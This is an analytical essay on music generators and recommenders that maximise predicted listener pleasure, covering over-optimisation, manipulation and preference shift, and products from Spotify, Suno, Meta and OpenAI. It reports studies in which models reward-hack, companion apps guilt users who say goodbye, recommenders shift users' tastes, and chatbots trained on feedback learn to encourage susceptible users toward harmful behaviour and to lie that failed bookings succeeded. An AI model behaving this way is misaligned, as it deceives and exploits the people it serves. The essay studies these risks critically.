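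In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) trained a model that takes in sound and text to answer questions about a recording as a particular person would. They built profiles of 85 people from their Reddit posts, many of which were about music, and report that training improved the model's imitation of ten people it had not encountered. They list reward models among the possible uses. However, their test compares the model's answers with what those people had written, which may not reflect how much they enjoy the music.

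### The arithmetic of over-optimisation

How much pleasure would a listener get if a system maximised the score of a better-than-chance predictor? Suppose the true pleasure a listener gets from a generator's pieces follows a standard normal distribution, so an average piece is worth 0 and about two-thirds of pieces are worth between −1 and 1. The predictor's score is the true pleasure plus an independent error with the same variance.

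A piece with a very high score is usually both better and luckier than average. Quality and luck vary equally, so each contributes half of the score on average. The top-scoring piece out of 10 scores about 2.2 on average and is truly worth 1.1. The top-scoring piece out of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The music keeps getting better as the number of pieces grows, but its true value rises only half as much as its score.

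With a drift penalty in training, average pleasure again rises half as much as the average score. The best tuned generator raises the score by 2 and pleasure by 1 at β = 1, and raises them by 4 and 2 at β = 0.5.

A predictor this good would rank 75 per cent of random pairs correctly, roughly what the best models achieve for average taste. The same calculation gives the true worth of the selected piece for other levels of accuracy:

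| Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 65% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.2 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, a thousand attempts produce a piece that the listener enjoys more than about 84 per cent of the generator's ordinary output. A predictor with 75 per cent accuracy does slightly better in ten attempts. The lower rows may be more relevant than they look, because people's choices are inconsistent, which makes a predictor tested against them seem less accurate than it is.

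### When errors have heavy tails

The calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are more common. Suppose one piece in a thousand contains an odd sound that adds 20 points to the score without adding to the pleasure. A batch of 10 will almost never include one, and the top-scoring piece in a batch of 100 is still worth about 1.6 on average. A batch of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, which is then chosen however dull it is, so searching the larger batch lowers the average worth of the chosen piece to about 1.0.

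When errors have truly heavy tails, a search can always find a larger one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors have much heavier tails than true value does, and the two are independent, the value of the highest-scoring outputs falls back to the average as the required score increases. If both have light tails and true value has no upper limit, the value of those outputs can rise indefinitely.

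They also proved that a drift penalty may not help with heavy tails. If the odd sound adds 2,000 points, a generator that makes it once in a hundred pieces instead of once in a thousand raises its average score by 18. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.014. The penalty hardly increases because 99 per cent of the output is unchanged.

No one knows whether music predictors make errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They acknowledge that in practice errors are probably not independent of true value. A predictor might, for instance, overrate the lush production that a listener already likes. A simple precaution is to cap the score so that no piece can receive an enormous reward.

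### Pushing real generators harder

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tuned a small piano music generator to maximise predicted "content enjoyment", a Meta model's estimate of the average rating of a ten-second excerpt. Training took 50 minutes on one graphics card. Fourteen people from a computer science department rated the tuned generator's pieces about 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the original's. The tuned generator's pieces had more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of loudness.

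Many of these pieces also scored higher than recordings of Oscar Peterson and of Vladimir Ashkenazy playing Chopin, which Jonason and colleagues regard as a fault in the predictor. When they trained for five times as long and removed the drift penalty, predicted enjoyment went up again, but the pieces became much more alike. The 14 listeners rated only the moderately tuned music, so the experiment can't show whether people would have enjoyed any of the later pieces.

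*TuneJury* shows that the same method can help one generator and harm another. It adjusted the starting noise of two generators to raise the predicted score. TangoFlux's average score rose from −0.98 to 0.58, its output's distance from a reference set of real music fell from 4.3 to 2.0, and the output matched the prompts better. SAO-small's score rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but its output's distance from real music increased from 1.1 to 1.6, and the output matched the prompts slightly less well.

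A likely explanation is that TangoFlux had obvious faults, which the predictor could detect and the optimiser could repair. SAO-small had fewer, so more of its gain had to come from the predictor's mistakes. In another test, the team had a third generator make 900 pieces, then trained it on the 90 with the highest scores. One round of this raised the score, but over repeated rounds the score collapsed, and by the third it was below the starting point.

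No listeners judged any of these optimised pieces. Distance from real music is a poor substitute for listeners' judgements, since a piece can be both unusual and delightful. But when a generator's output gets stranger and also follows instructions less well, the result is probably not a new style.

The problem is easier to hear in live accompaniment. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to play chords under a melody as a musician performs it, with a reward for harmony that fits. The program learned to repeat a few simple, safe chords, and a drift penalty did not prevent this. The team then trained a second model to tell the program's chords from those in real music, and rewarded the program for chords that this model classified as real. The chords became more varied,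 and in tests with 12 expert musicians the players felt more in control.

Monotony of this kind follows from the objective. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains, for images, that a generator without a drift penalty maximises its average reward by making only the highest-scoring output. The predictor scores each piece separately, so it gives the thousandth copy the same score as the first, even though a listener would have tired of it by then. Some developers add rules to counter this. *MuChator* adds one reward that penalises repeated artists in a list and another that discourages songs the user has recently enjoyed.

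### LUCID's simulated listener

LUCID, a Canadian company, runs music apps for older people with dementia and related conditions, and for people who want to focus, calm down or sleep. Its recommender selects existing songs. In *Affective Music Recommendation*, Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a system maximises how good a person is likely to feel. Someone with dementia may be unable to skip a song or report distress, so the team considered it unethical to test new selection methods on users and built a simulated listener instead.

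They trained the simulator on records from 939 users, covering 8,784 sessions and 57,822 song plays. Users had reported their valence (how pleasant they felt) and arousal (how energised they felt) before each session, and again after about 60 per cent of sessions. Given a person's history and a candidate song, the simulator predicts both feelings, whether the person will like the song and how much of it they will play. For people outside the training data, it explained 43 per cent of the variation in valence and 38 per cent in arousal, but only 16 per cent in engagement.

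The team then compared four policies, or rules for choosing the next song. The first picked songs at random. The second was a clone of the production policy, which had chosen songs in the live apps. The third, a greedy policy, always picked the song with the highest predicted feedback. The fourth started from the clone and was trained with DPO, with a drift penalty, to raise valence and arousal. Each policy chose five songs in a row, and after each song the simulator added its own predicted responses to the person's history.

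| Policy | Valence | Arousal | Chance of a "like" | Engagement | Share of catalogue used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.287 |
| Cloned production policy | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Penalised (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.022 |
| Greedy | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.002 |

Greedy maximisation raised predicted valence from 0.48 under the clone to 0.61, but it used only 0.2 per cent of the catalogue, or about 14 songs across all listeners. Predicted engagement fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so people in this simulation would have played less of each song. The penalised policy gained about 4 per cent in valence and arousal, lost 4 to 5 per cent in likes and engagement, and kept most of the clone's variety.

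All of these numbers come from the simulator. Chan and colleagues used the same simulator for training and scoring, so they stress that the penalised policy's gains may partly reflect the simulator's flaws. They are more confident in the general pattern than in the size of the gains.

Another of their tests gives a stronger reason to doubt the greedy policy's apparent gain, much of which is probably error. When they hid the candidate song from the simulator, the share of variation in valence that it explained fell only from 43 to 40 per cent, which is within the noise. Its accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the person's past behaviour and reported moods. Yet changing the songs moved its predicted valence from 0.20 to 0.61. The records contain only songs that one production policy had chosen, so the simulator had little basis for predicting responses to anything else. It even predicted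 that random songs were the most likely to be liked.

The objective was also crude because it rewarded higher arousal for everyone, including people using the app to fall asleep. Chan and colleagues propose changing the weights to suit what the user wants. They also suggest limiting how far one song may shift arousal and requiring a minimum level of variety. A company could test both constraints in the simulator before any patient heard the music.

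### What a better predictor would change

Predictors of individual taste are only around 60 to 65 per cent accurate, so a system that maximised predicted enjoyment would be more likely to produce monotony and mistakes than irresistible music. Listening tests by Cideron's and Jonason's teams found that moderate optimisation improves a generator. Further optimisation increasingly exploits the predictor's errors, and a listener who has an ordinary playlist available can easily switch to it.

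A better predictor would remove much of this accidental protection. In the normal model, raising accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent raises the true worth of the highest-scoring of 1,000 pieces from 1.0 to 3.1, and the score then tracks real pleasure closely. The generator would become the main limit, because selection can only choose from what it makes. When Ma and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best of ten clips from each of two small generators, listeners still preferred real music, though newer generators are much better.

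Even if the predictor were accurate on single pieces, the music would still be monotonous unless the predictor also took account of what the person had just heard and lowered a song's predicted pleasure as they tired of it. A system that maximised pleasure over a whole evening would then vary the music without an added rule. It would also be better at keeping someone listening, which makes the choice of signal more important.

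Developers could track this progress with a test that none of these studies ran on real listeners. They would train a predictor on one person's choices, wait a month, and measure how often it correctly predicts which of two newly generated pieces the person prefers. They would also need to repeat some pairs to measure how often the person makes the same choice again.

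## Manipulation: how an optimiser can gain by changing the listener

A system that maximises predicted pleasure can raise its score by making better music or, if its training counts ratings over many sessions, by making the listener easier to please. This second problem differs from over-optimisation because the listener may have reason to object even if the predictor is perfectly accurate and the higher ratings are sincere.

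### What counts as manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They call influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness and exploitation can each occur without the other, so it helps to test for them separately, and also to test whether the influence bypasses reason, as an older idea of manipulation holds.

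Most people would call a music generator manipulative if its records showed that one listener stays longer after a sad song when she is alone in the evening, and it played her such a song just as she was about to log off. They would not say the same of a ballad that moves a listener to tears or a film score that makes an empty corridor seem dangerous.

The hidden-influence account leads to the same conclusions. The listener knows the ballad is making her cry. Few viewers pay attention to a film's score, but they know films have scores and could notice this one if they listened for it. The lonely listener hears the sad song, but she can't easily find out why it came on when it did.

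The account has trouble with a case where the app instead tells her it will be sad if she leaves and has made one last song for her. Nothing about this is hidden, yet it still seems manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same objection using guilt trips and nagging, which are hard for their targets to miss. The philosopher Radim Belohrad has suggested that only the intention needs to be hidden. But a generator could arrive at the lonely-evening timing by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

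Whether the generator bypasses reason depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. If it means that deliberation plays no part, as people imagine with subliminal advertising, the generator would not be manipulating the lonely listener, because she still decides whether to stay. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, the ballad, the film score and nearly all other music would be manipulative.

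Exploiting weakness fits the cases better. The ballad doesn't need to exploit a weakness. The film score may use reflexes, but the viewer chose that by buying a ticket. The generator uses the listener's loneliness to keep her listening. A friend who sent her the same song that evening would also be acting on her loneliness, but would be pleased if she felt better and went to bed. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless", which the paper treats as one of several growing worries about data collection.

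Manipulation steers a decision, so an emotional effect alone is not manipulation. One tactic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is to induce an emotion that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. Crying at a ballad involves no such misjudgement of a choice. But the lonely listener may stay because her sadness makes logging off seem bleaker than it would be. The same song and tears would be harmless if she had asked for sad songs late at night and wanted to stay up with them.

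A reasonable test for manipulation by a music service is whether the system exploits a listener's weakness to steer her decision and raise its own score, in a way she would reject if she understood it. Hiding the influence makes it harder to resist, but influence can be manipulative without being hidden.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companions, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, provide a real example of manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. The apps replied to 37 per cent of the 1,200 farewells with an emotional tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

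The team then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. In the most effective case, the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the increase, rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it. Sending one more reply to an irritating chatbot is much less engagement than spending an evening on it, but the result is still a clear instance of engagement rising without pleasure.

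A music generator could do something similar without words. If it could predict when someone was about to leave, it could start a long build-up at that moment.

### A worked example of preference shift

A change in taste affects every later session, whereas the lonely-evening song affects only one decision. Suppose a system plays either varied music or repetitive loops in each session and collects the rating the listener gives at the time. At first, she rates varied music 7 out of 10 and loops 5. After five sessions of loops, she rates varied music 4 and loops 8.

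Over 20 sessions, varied music scores 20 × 7 = 140 points. Shifting her taste scores 5 × 5 = 25 points while she gets used to loops and 15 × 8 = 120 afterwards, a total of 145. A system that maximises the 20-session total will therefore shift her taste. Over 10 sessions, varied music scores 70 and the shift scores 25 + 40 = 65, so a system that maximises the 10-session total will leave her taste alone. The two plans tie at 15 sessions, because loops score ten points less than varied music over the first five sessions and one point more in each later session.

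By her original tastes, 20 sessions of loops are worth only 100 points. The system has gained 5 points by choosing something she would originally have rated 40 points lower.

The system can do this without any concept of taste, using only records showing that people rate loops more highly after several sessions of hearing them. A system that maximised only the next rating would never start playing her loops, because she rates them 5 and the alternative 7. But if a friend's playlist had already changed her ratings to 8 for loops and 4 for the alternative, it would play her nothing but loops.

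Real tastes may not shift so easily. In the repeated-melody experiment by Gold and colleagues, liking fell when the repeats came close together. An optimiser might therefore have to space the loops out, and perhaps no schedule would work.

### Recommenders that shift simulated users

An ordinary training method can find such a shift when one exists. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who chose items from a recommender's lists. After each choice, a user's tastes could move towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. The simulation also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

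One recommender maximised engagement at the next choice, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. The team scored both by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random lists:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
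| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users away from their original tastes and into one small region of possible tastes. The short-term recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less far. The penalised version was also rewarded for serving users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed from random lists. It got about 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised long-term version, but served both of those sets of tastes far better.

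A real service can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, giving it a score of 1.28 by original tastes when the true figure was −0.08. An audit based on such a model might identify a harmful recommender but understate the harm.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the optimiser gained by shifting users' tastes, and they acknowledge that real users are more complicated. The experiment is good evidence that optimisers will exploit malleable tastes, but it doesn't measure how malleable people's tastes are.

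### Whose tastes should count

The loops are a success if the listener's later tastes count and a failure if her earlier ones do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change the very function that scores them. Three of the objectives they compare give these totals for the listener's 20 sessions:

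| Tastes used to score every session | Stay varied | Shift to loops |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | 140 | 145 |
| Her tastes at the end | 140 | 160 |
| Her tastes at the start | 140 | 100 |

Scoring each session by the listener's tastes at the time seems natural, since she is the one hearing the music, and recommenders trained on long-run clicks implicitly do this. The paper proves that, in a simple class of cases, over a long enough period this objective always favours influencing the listener if the average reward afterwards is higher than any available without influence. In the loops example, the average reward is 8 after the change and at most 7 without it, so a system that optimises over a long enough period will always make the change.

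Scoring by the listener's final tastes gives the system credit for changing those tastes, although hindsight seems wiser because people often learn what they value. This scoring method favours loops even over 10 sessions, by 80 points to 70.

Serving the tastes she started with protects her from the loops, but if she had started out loving loops, the system would keep bringing her back to them after she had tired of them. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows another danger. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this original ambition makes him miserable by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. A musical equivalent might be someone who longs to love free jazz and is given years of it without enjoying it.

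Carroll and colleagues also consider using the tastes a person would have developed without the system, forbidding any influence on tastes, looking only one step ahead, and choosing one set of tastes as correct. They find that every option either permits influence people may not want or rules out too much. Their most cautious proposal requires the system to be at least as good as no system, judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. Whether the loops meet this requirement depends on what the listener would do without the system. If she would otherwise hear varied radio, the loops fail, because by her original tastes they are worth 100 and the radio 140. If she would otherwise sit in silence, they pass.

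Making the system short-sighted would prevent the shift in the loops example, but it can cause other harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that chatbots also need longer horizons, because immediate satisfaction doesn't reflect slow harms such as emotional dependence and lost skills.

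This conflicts less with the loops example than it seems, because adding up 20 ratings given in the moment is different from asking how someone is doing after 20 sessions. A long horizon makes it more dangerous to maximise the summed ratings, but it makes the later answer more informative. Asking afterwards still doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the system has changed the person who answers.

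### Chatbots that target susceptible users

A system can also manipulate people without changing their tastes, by finding the few who will reward bad behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small, safety-trained chatbots and repeatedly trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and susceptible users gave better feedback when it encouraged them to give in.

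The chatbot learned to encourage susceptible users within a few rounds of training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another setting, its ticket-booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

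Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead of lying to them, which was harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users.

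The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones to be gullible or overdependent. The chatbot still targeted gullible users when the researchers did not tell it about their gullibility, and harmful behaviour also emerged in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. The chatbots were far weaker than those of late 2026, which would presumably be better at telling users apart.

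These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so optimising over a short horizon doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. Measuring average satisfaction wouldn't reveal it either, because the people the chatbot harms give it a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with models tuned to individual users. A generator trained separately on each listener wouldn't even have to learn which listeners were susceptible.

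### Tests in people

The closest musical test involves what a recommender tells people about a song. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played 30 people ten-second excerpts of songs whose appeal to them was known from earlier ratings. Before each excerpt, one of three recommenders predicted whether the person would like it. The recommenders were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time.

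A "dislike" prediction lowered the rating of a song the person liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" prediction raised the rating of a disliked song by 0.55. In comparisons of the same songs, "dislike" predictions lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more when they came from the most accurate recommender than when they came from the least accurate one. Accuracy made no detectable difference to the effect of "like" predictions. A service that people trust may therefore be better at lowering their opinion of a song than at raising it.

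A system trained on ratings could learn to label its songs as perfect matches, which would raise its score without improving the music. But people gave their ratings straight after each excerpt, so the experiment can't show whether their tastes had changed or only their ratings.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

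The paper's sample sizes imply that about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had chosen the AI to begin with. Most of the gap therefore came from people who became keener on humans after talking to one, rather than from a shift towards AI. Both groups moved towards what they had just tried, and they may simply have learned that it was better than they had feared.

A 28-day trial with 981 people gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day on randomly assigned topics. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI for discussing personal matters, but only when the conversations became personal. The trial did not test whether a system would cause this shift to raise its own score, but it does show that a month of use can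 change whom people want to talk to. A system that maximised use over months could exploit that change.

What a system selects also affects mood. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. A passing change in mood is weak evidence about lasting taste, but the lonely-evening case requires only a passing change.

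Some listeners may be easier to influence because they help to make the music. Morgan and Ackerman argue in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* that creative work with an AI requires people to share unfinished ideas and suspend judgement, which makes the AI's praise more powerful. They propose experiments to test this but have not run any. If they are right, a songwriting app that praises every draft would be riskier than an app that only plays music.

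### Why education and art are different

Teachers and critics also change people's tastes, often deliberately, and many of those people are grateful. Suppose the loops in the worked example were string quartets, with the same numbers. The listener would rate quartets 5 at first and 8 after five sessions, while her old favourites fell from 7 to 4. A patient optimiser would make the change for the same five points, but many people would call it a musical education. Carroll and colleagues show more generally that the same mathematics can seem acceptable or alarming depending on the story told about it. The difference between the cases must therefore lie outside the ratings.

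One difference is consent. Someone who takes a music appreciation course is asking for their taste to change, but someone who opens an app to hear a song is not. Consent is an incomplete test, though, because nobody knows in advance what it will be like to love string quartets, and few children choose their first music lessons. Asking whether the listener approves afterwards isn't enough either, since the loop lover also approves.

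Another difference is the purpose of the influence. A good teacher has succeeded when the student no longer needs lessons, whereas the system in the example profits only if the listener keeps coming back. Teachers need paying students too, so this is a difference of degree. The difference becomes clearer if we ask whether the operator would still want the change if it brought in no extra ratings or listening time.

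It also matters whether the listener keeps her old enjoyment. If she came to rate quartets 8 and still rated her old favourites 7, she would have gained a new pleasure without losing any. But the loops lowered her enjoyment of varied music from 7 to 4, so if she went back to it, she would enjoy it less than she used to.

Art often changes people without their consent, and a difficult album can permanently spoil easier ones. But a closed loop can monitor each listener and keep adjusting the music until that person gives in, which the composer of an album doesn't do. Unlike a critic, it also gives the listener no argument to disagree with.

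A service might reply that any order of songs influences taste, so it can't be blamed for choosing one. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers it with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

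## Evidence from deployed services, courts and regulators

To reshape someone's taste, an optimiser would need to be part of a product they use week after week. As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to sell a product that generates music to maximise an individual's predicted pleasure. But several companies have some of the parts needed to build one, and economists, juries and regulators have examined related products such as recommenders and social media feeds.

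### Spotify's plans for generation

Spotify (2026) told investors on 21 May that its service was moving from curation and recommendation towards generation. According to Spotify's summary of the event, the shift relies on a "Large Taste Model" trained on trillions of records of how people use its music, podcasts and audiobooks. The company reports 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day, or about 4,500 for each of its 761 million active users, so most signals must be much smaller events than choosing or skipping a song.

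So far, very little of this generated media is music. Prompted Playlists turn a written request into a list of existing recordings. Personal Podcasts are newly generated audio, such as a daily briefing for one listener. Spotify's *Meet Studio* describes an app that uses a person's inbox, calendar and listening history to make these podcasts on request. The app recommends music but does not generate it.

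Spotify has signed licences with Universal Music Group and its publishing arm for a tool that will let paying subscribers make covers and remixes of songs by artists who agree to take part. TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Spotify aims to launch the tool in the first quarter of 2027 for up to an extra $5 a month. Under the plans so far, fans would create the new versions themselves rather than receive versions a model predicts they will enjoy.

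Spotify says it aims for "Time Well Spent" and is "not focused on maximizing engagement at any cost". It argues that people may spend time on things they regret, but are less willing to pay for them. This is a good reason to expect better behaviour from a subscription service than from one funded by advertising, but it is much weaker for the 483 million Spotify users on the free tier. At the event where Spotify made this argument, the executive in charge of subscriptions said that the free tier builds habits that later lead to subscriptions. The chief financial officer listed engagement, revenue, efficiency and retention, but not regret, as the measures behind the company's investments.

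The early results that Spotify gave investors are also measures of use. The taste model led people to save 9 per cent more songs from Autoplay, which keeps music going when a playlist ends. People also interacted nearly 20 per cent more with the messages of Spotify's AI DJ. A save is better evidence of liking than a minute played, because the listener has to do something to keep the song, but it doesn't show whether they were glad they spent the evening listening.

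### AI personas

On 11 August, Carman (2026) reported in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that Spotify would soon label artist profiles created by AI. Spotify announced that it would also leave these "AI Personas" out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. Listeners can still search for them, and if they follow one, its music returns to their recommendations.

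Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* defines a persona as an artist with an AI-generated, photorealistic human identity, whose music may be entirely human-made. Because the rule depends on the artist's picture, an artist with a cartoon portrait could apparently release only generated songs without getting the badge. Spotify justifies the rule by saying that listeners dislike discovering that a seemingly human artist doesn't exist, which is a complaint about deception rather than overuse.

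This policy would do little to restrain a personal generator, because a song made for one listener needs no artist profile. Spotify could generate it without breaking its own rule. The company also says it tunes its algorithms to highlight "authentic human artists", but it can change that at any time.

### Suno and the pull of average taste

Suno, which turns written requests into finished songs, comes closer to per-listener generation. Its My Taste feature, released with the v5.5 model in March 2026, learns a user's favourite genres and moods. When the user types a few styles and clicks a magic-wand button, the software writes a fuller description that reflects their "listening and creation habits" (Suno, *My Taste*). My Taste is on by default, but users can edit the profile or turn the feature off.

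Suno's My Taste personalises the request for a song. Suno doesn't describe any step that predicts how much the listener would enjoy a finished song and then changes the song to raise that prediction. My Taste therefore resembles the written profiles that Mao and colleagues tested, which improved the match to people's taste without maximising anything. Users also have to ask for each song, which gives them a natural place to stop.

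Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) describes a second feature, which does alter the generator for one person. Only paying subscribers can use it. They upload at least six of their own tracks to train a personal version of the model, and can make up to three versions. Each is trained to match the sound of the person's own music, but a songwriter may well prefer listening to something else.

The v6 models added finer control. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) says that users can change one section of a song without altering the rest by describing the change in plain language, such as giving the chorus to a gospel choir. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* reports that a track starts playing within seconds of the request. Both abilities would help an optimiser keep the verse a listener loves while replacing the chorus.

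Suno made one of its new models, v6-wild, deliberately less predictable. According to the newsletter Product -1, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, explained that a model had overfitted to what people enjoy on average, which pushed its output towards pop. This is a second-hand account of an informal remark, but The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* mentions "preference signals" in connection with v6, and the pattern is what one would expect from the computer studies. Pop may simply be the safest way to please a crowd. Using a separate score for each listener would remove the pull towards the crowd's favourite, but might replace it with a pull towards the listener's own.

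*How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) sets out Suno's principles for responsible development. Suno commits to original songs, to watermarks, and to download limits intended to stop people from flooding streaming services. The principles do not mention how long people listen or whether they find it hard to stop.

### Feeds of generated video

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) promised that the feed would "become more personalized over time". Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) announced its European launch that November, and Social Media Today later reported a trial of a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta's help pages still had instructions for using Vibes in late August 2026.

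Meta doesn't appear to have published a ranking goal for Vibes. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, last updated in December 2023, covers the company's products in general and says their systems help select content people are "most likely to engage with". In April 2026, its list of explanations for individual products had no entry for Vibes.

OpenAI's Sora app opened a few days after Vibes, with quite different stated goals. In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI promised to favour creativity and "active participation, not passive scrolling". Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could switch off personalisation and limit continuous scrolling for teenagers. The signals the algorithm used were more conventional than these goals. They included views, likes, comments and remixes, and could extend to a person's ChatGPT history. OpenAI did not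 publish how much weight it gave to remixes, which suggest participation, relative to views, which suggest scrolling.

At the launch, OpenAI also pledged that most users looking back over six months should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that it would discontinue the service if it couldn't achieve this, as Messina quoted it on Product Hunt. The pledge amounts to a test of reflective endorsement. OpenAI discontinued the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The closure is poor evidence that Sora failed the test, since companies close products for many reasons.

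Fortune (2025) reported that both feeds were "highly personalized" in that they recommended videos based on past engagement. But users still made the videos and the algorithm chose among them, which is the arrangement Karpathy called a very poor optimiser.

Generated media may come to fit its audience better without anyone building a personal generator. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* argues that cheap generation lets people fill ever smaller niches, while existing algorithms find the audience for each. Its example is AI content about a deadly flood in Texas. When thousands of people watch their own statistics and make more of whatever does well, together they slowly optimise for engagement. But they can only aim at a niche, because making a clip for a single viewer wouldn't be profitable.

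### Engagement against stated preference

Experiments on social media can at least show how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each of about 800 users, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets, including on whether they wanted to see tweets of that kind.

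Of the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the newest political tweets. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to the newest ones, but they slightly preferred its selection across tweets of all kinds, so ranking by engagement still partly reflected their taste.

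When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger but may have favoured the users' own side more. Ranking by stated preference may therefore have its own side effects.

The audit compared tweets at one moment, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed what people saw for seven weeks. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made people's views on some political questions more conservative, but switching it off did not move views back.

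A likely reason is that people who received the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. This is preference shift, or close to it, in real users of a commercial service, although nobody has shown that the change in opinion helped the algorithm meet its objective. A music service also stores the results of past listening, such as saved songs and a taste profile, so switching off a harmful optimiser might not undo its effects there either.

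The gap between engagement and stated preference also applies to music, although hostility towards political opponents has no obvious equivalent in a song made for one person. In music, the gap probably consists of songs that people leave playing but would never ask for. A service could measure it in the same way, by asking listeners to rate what its algorithm played alongside music from another source.

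### Self-control and social media

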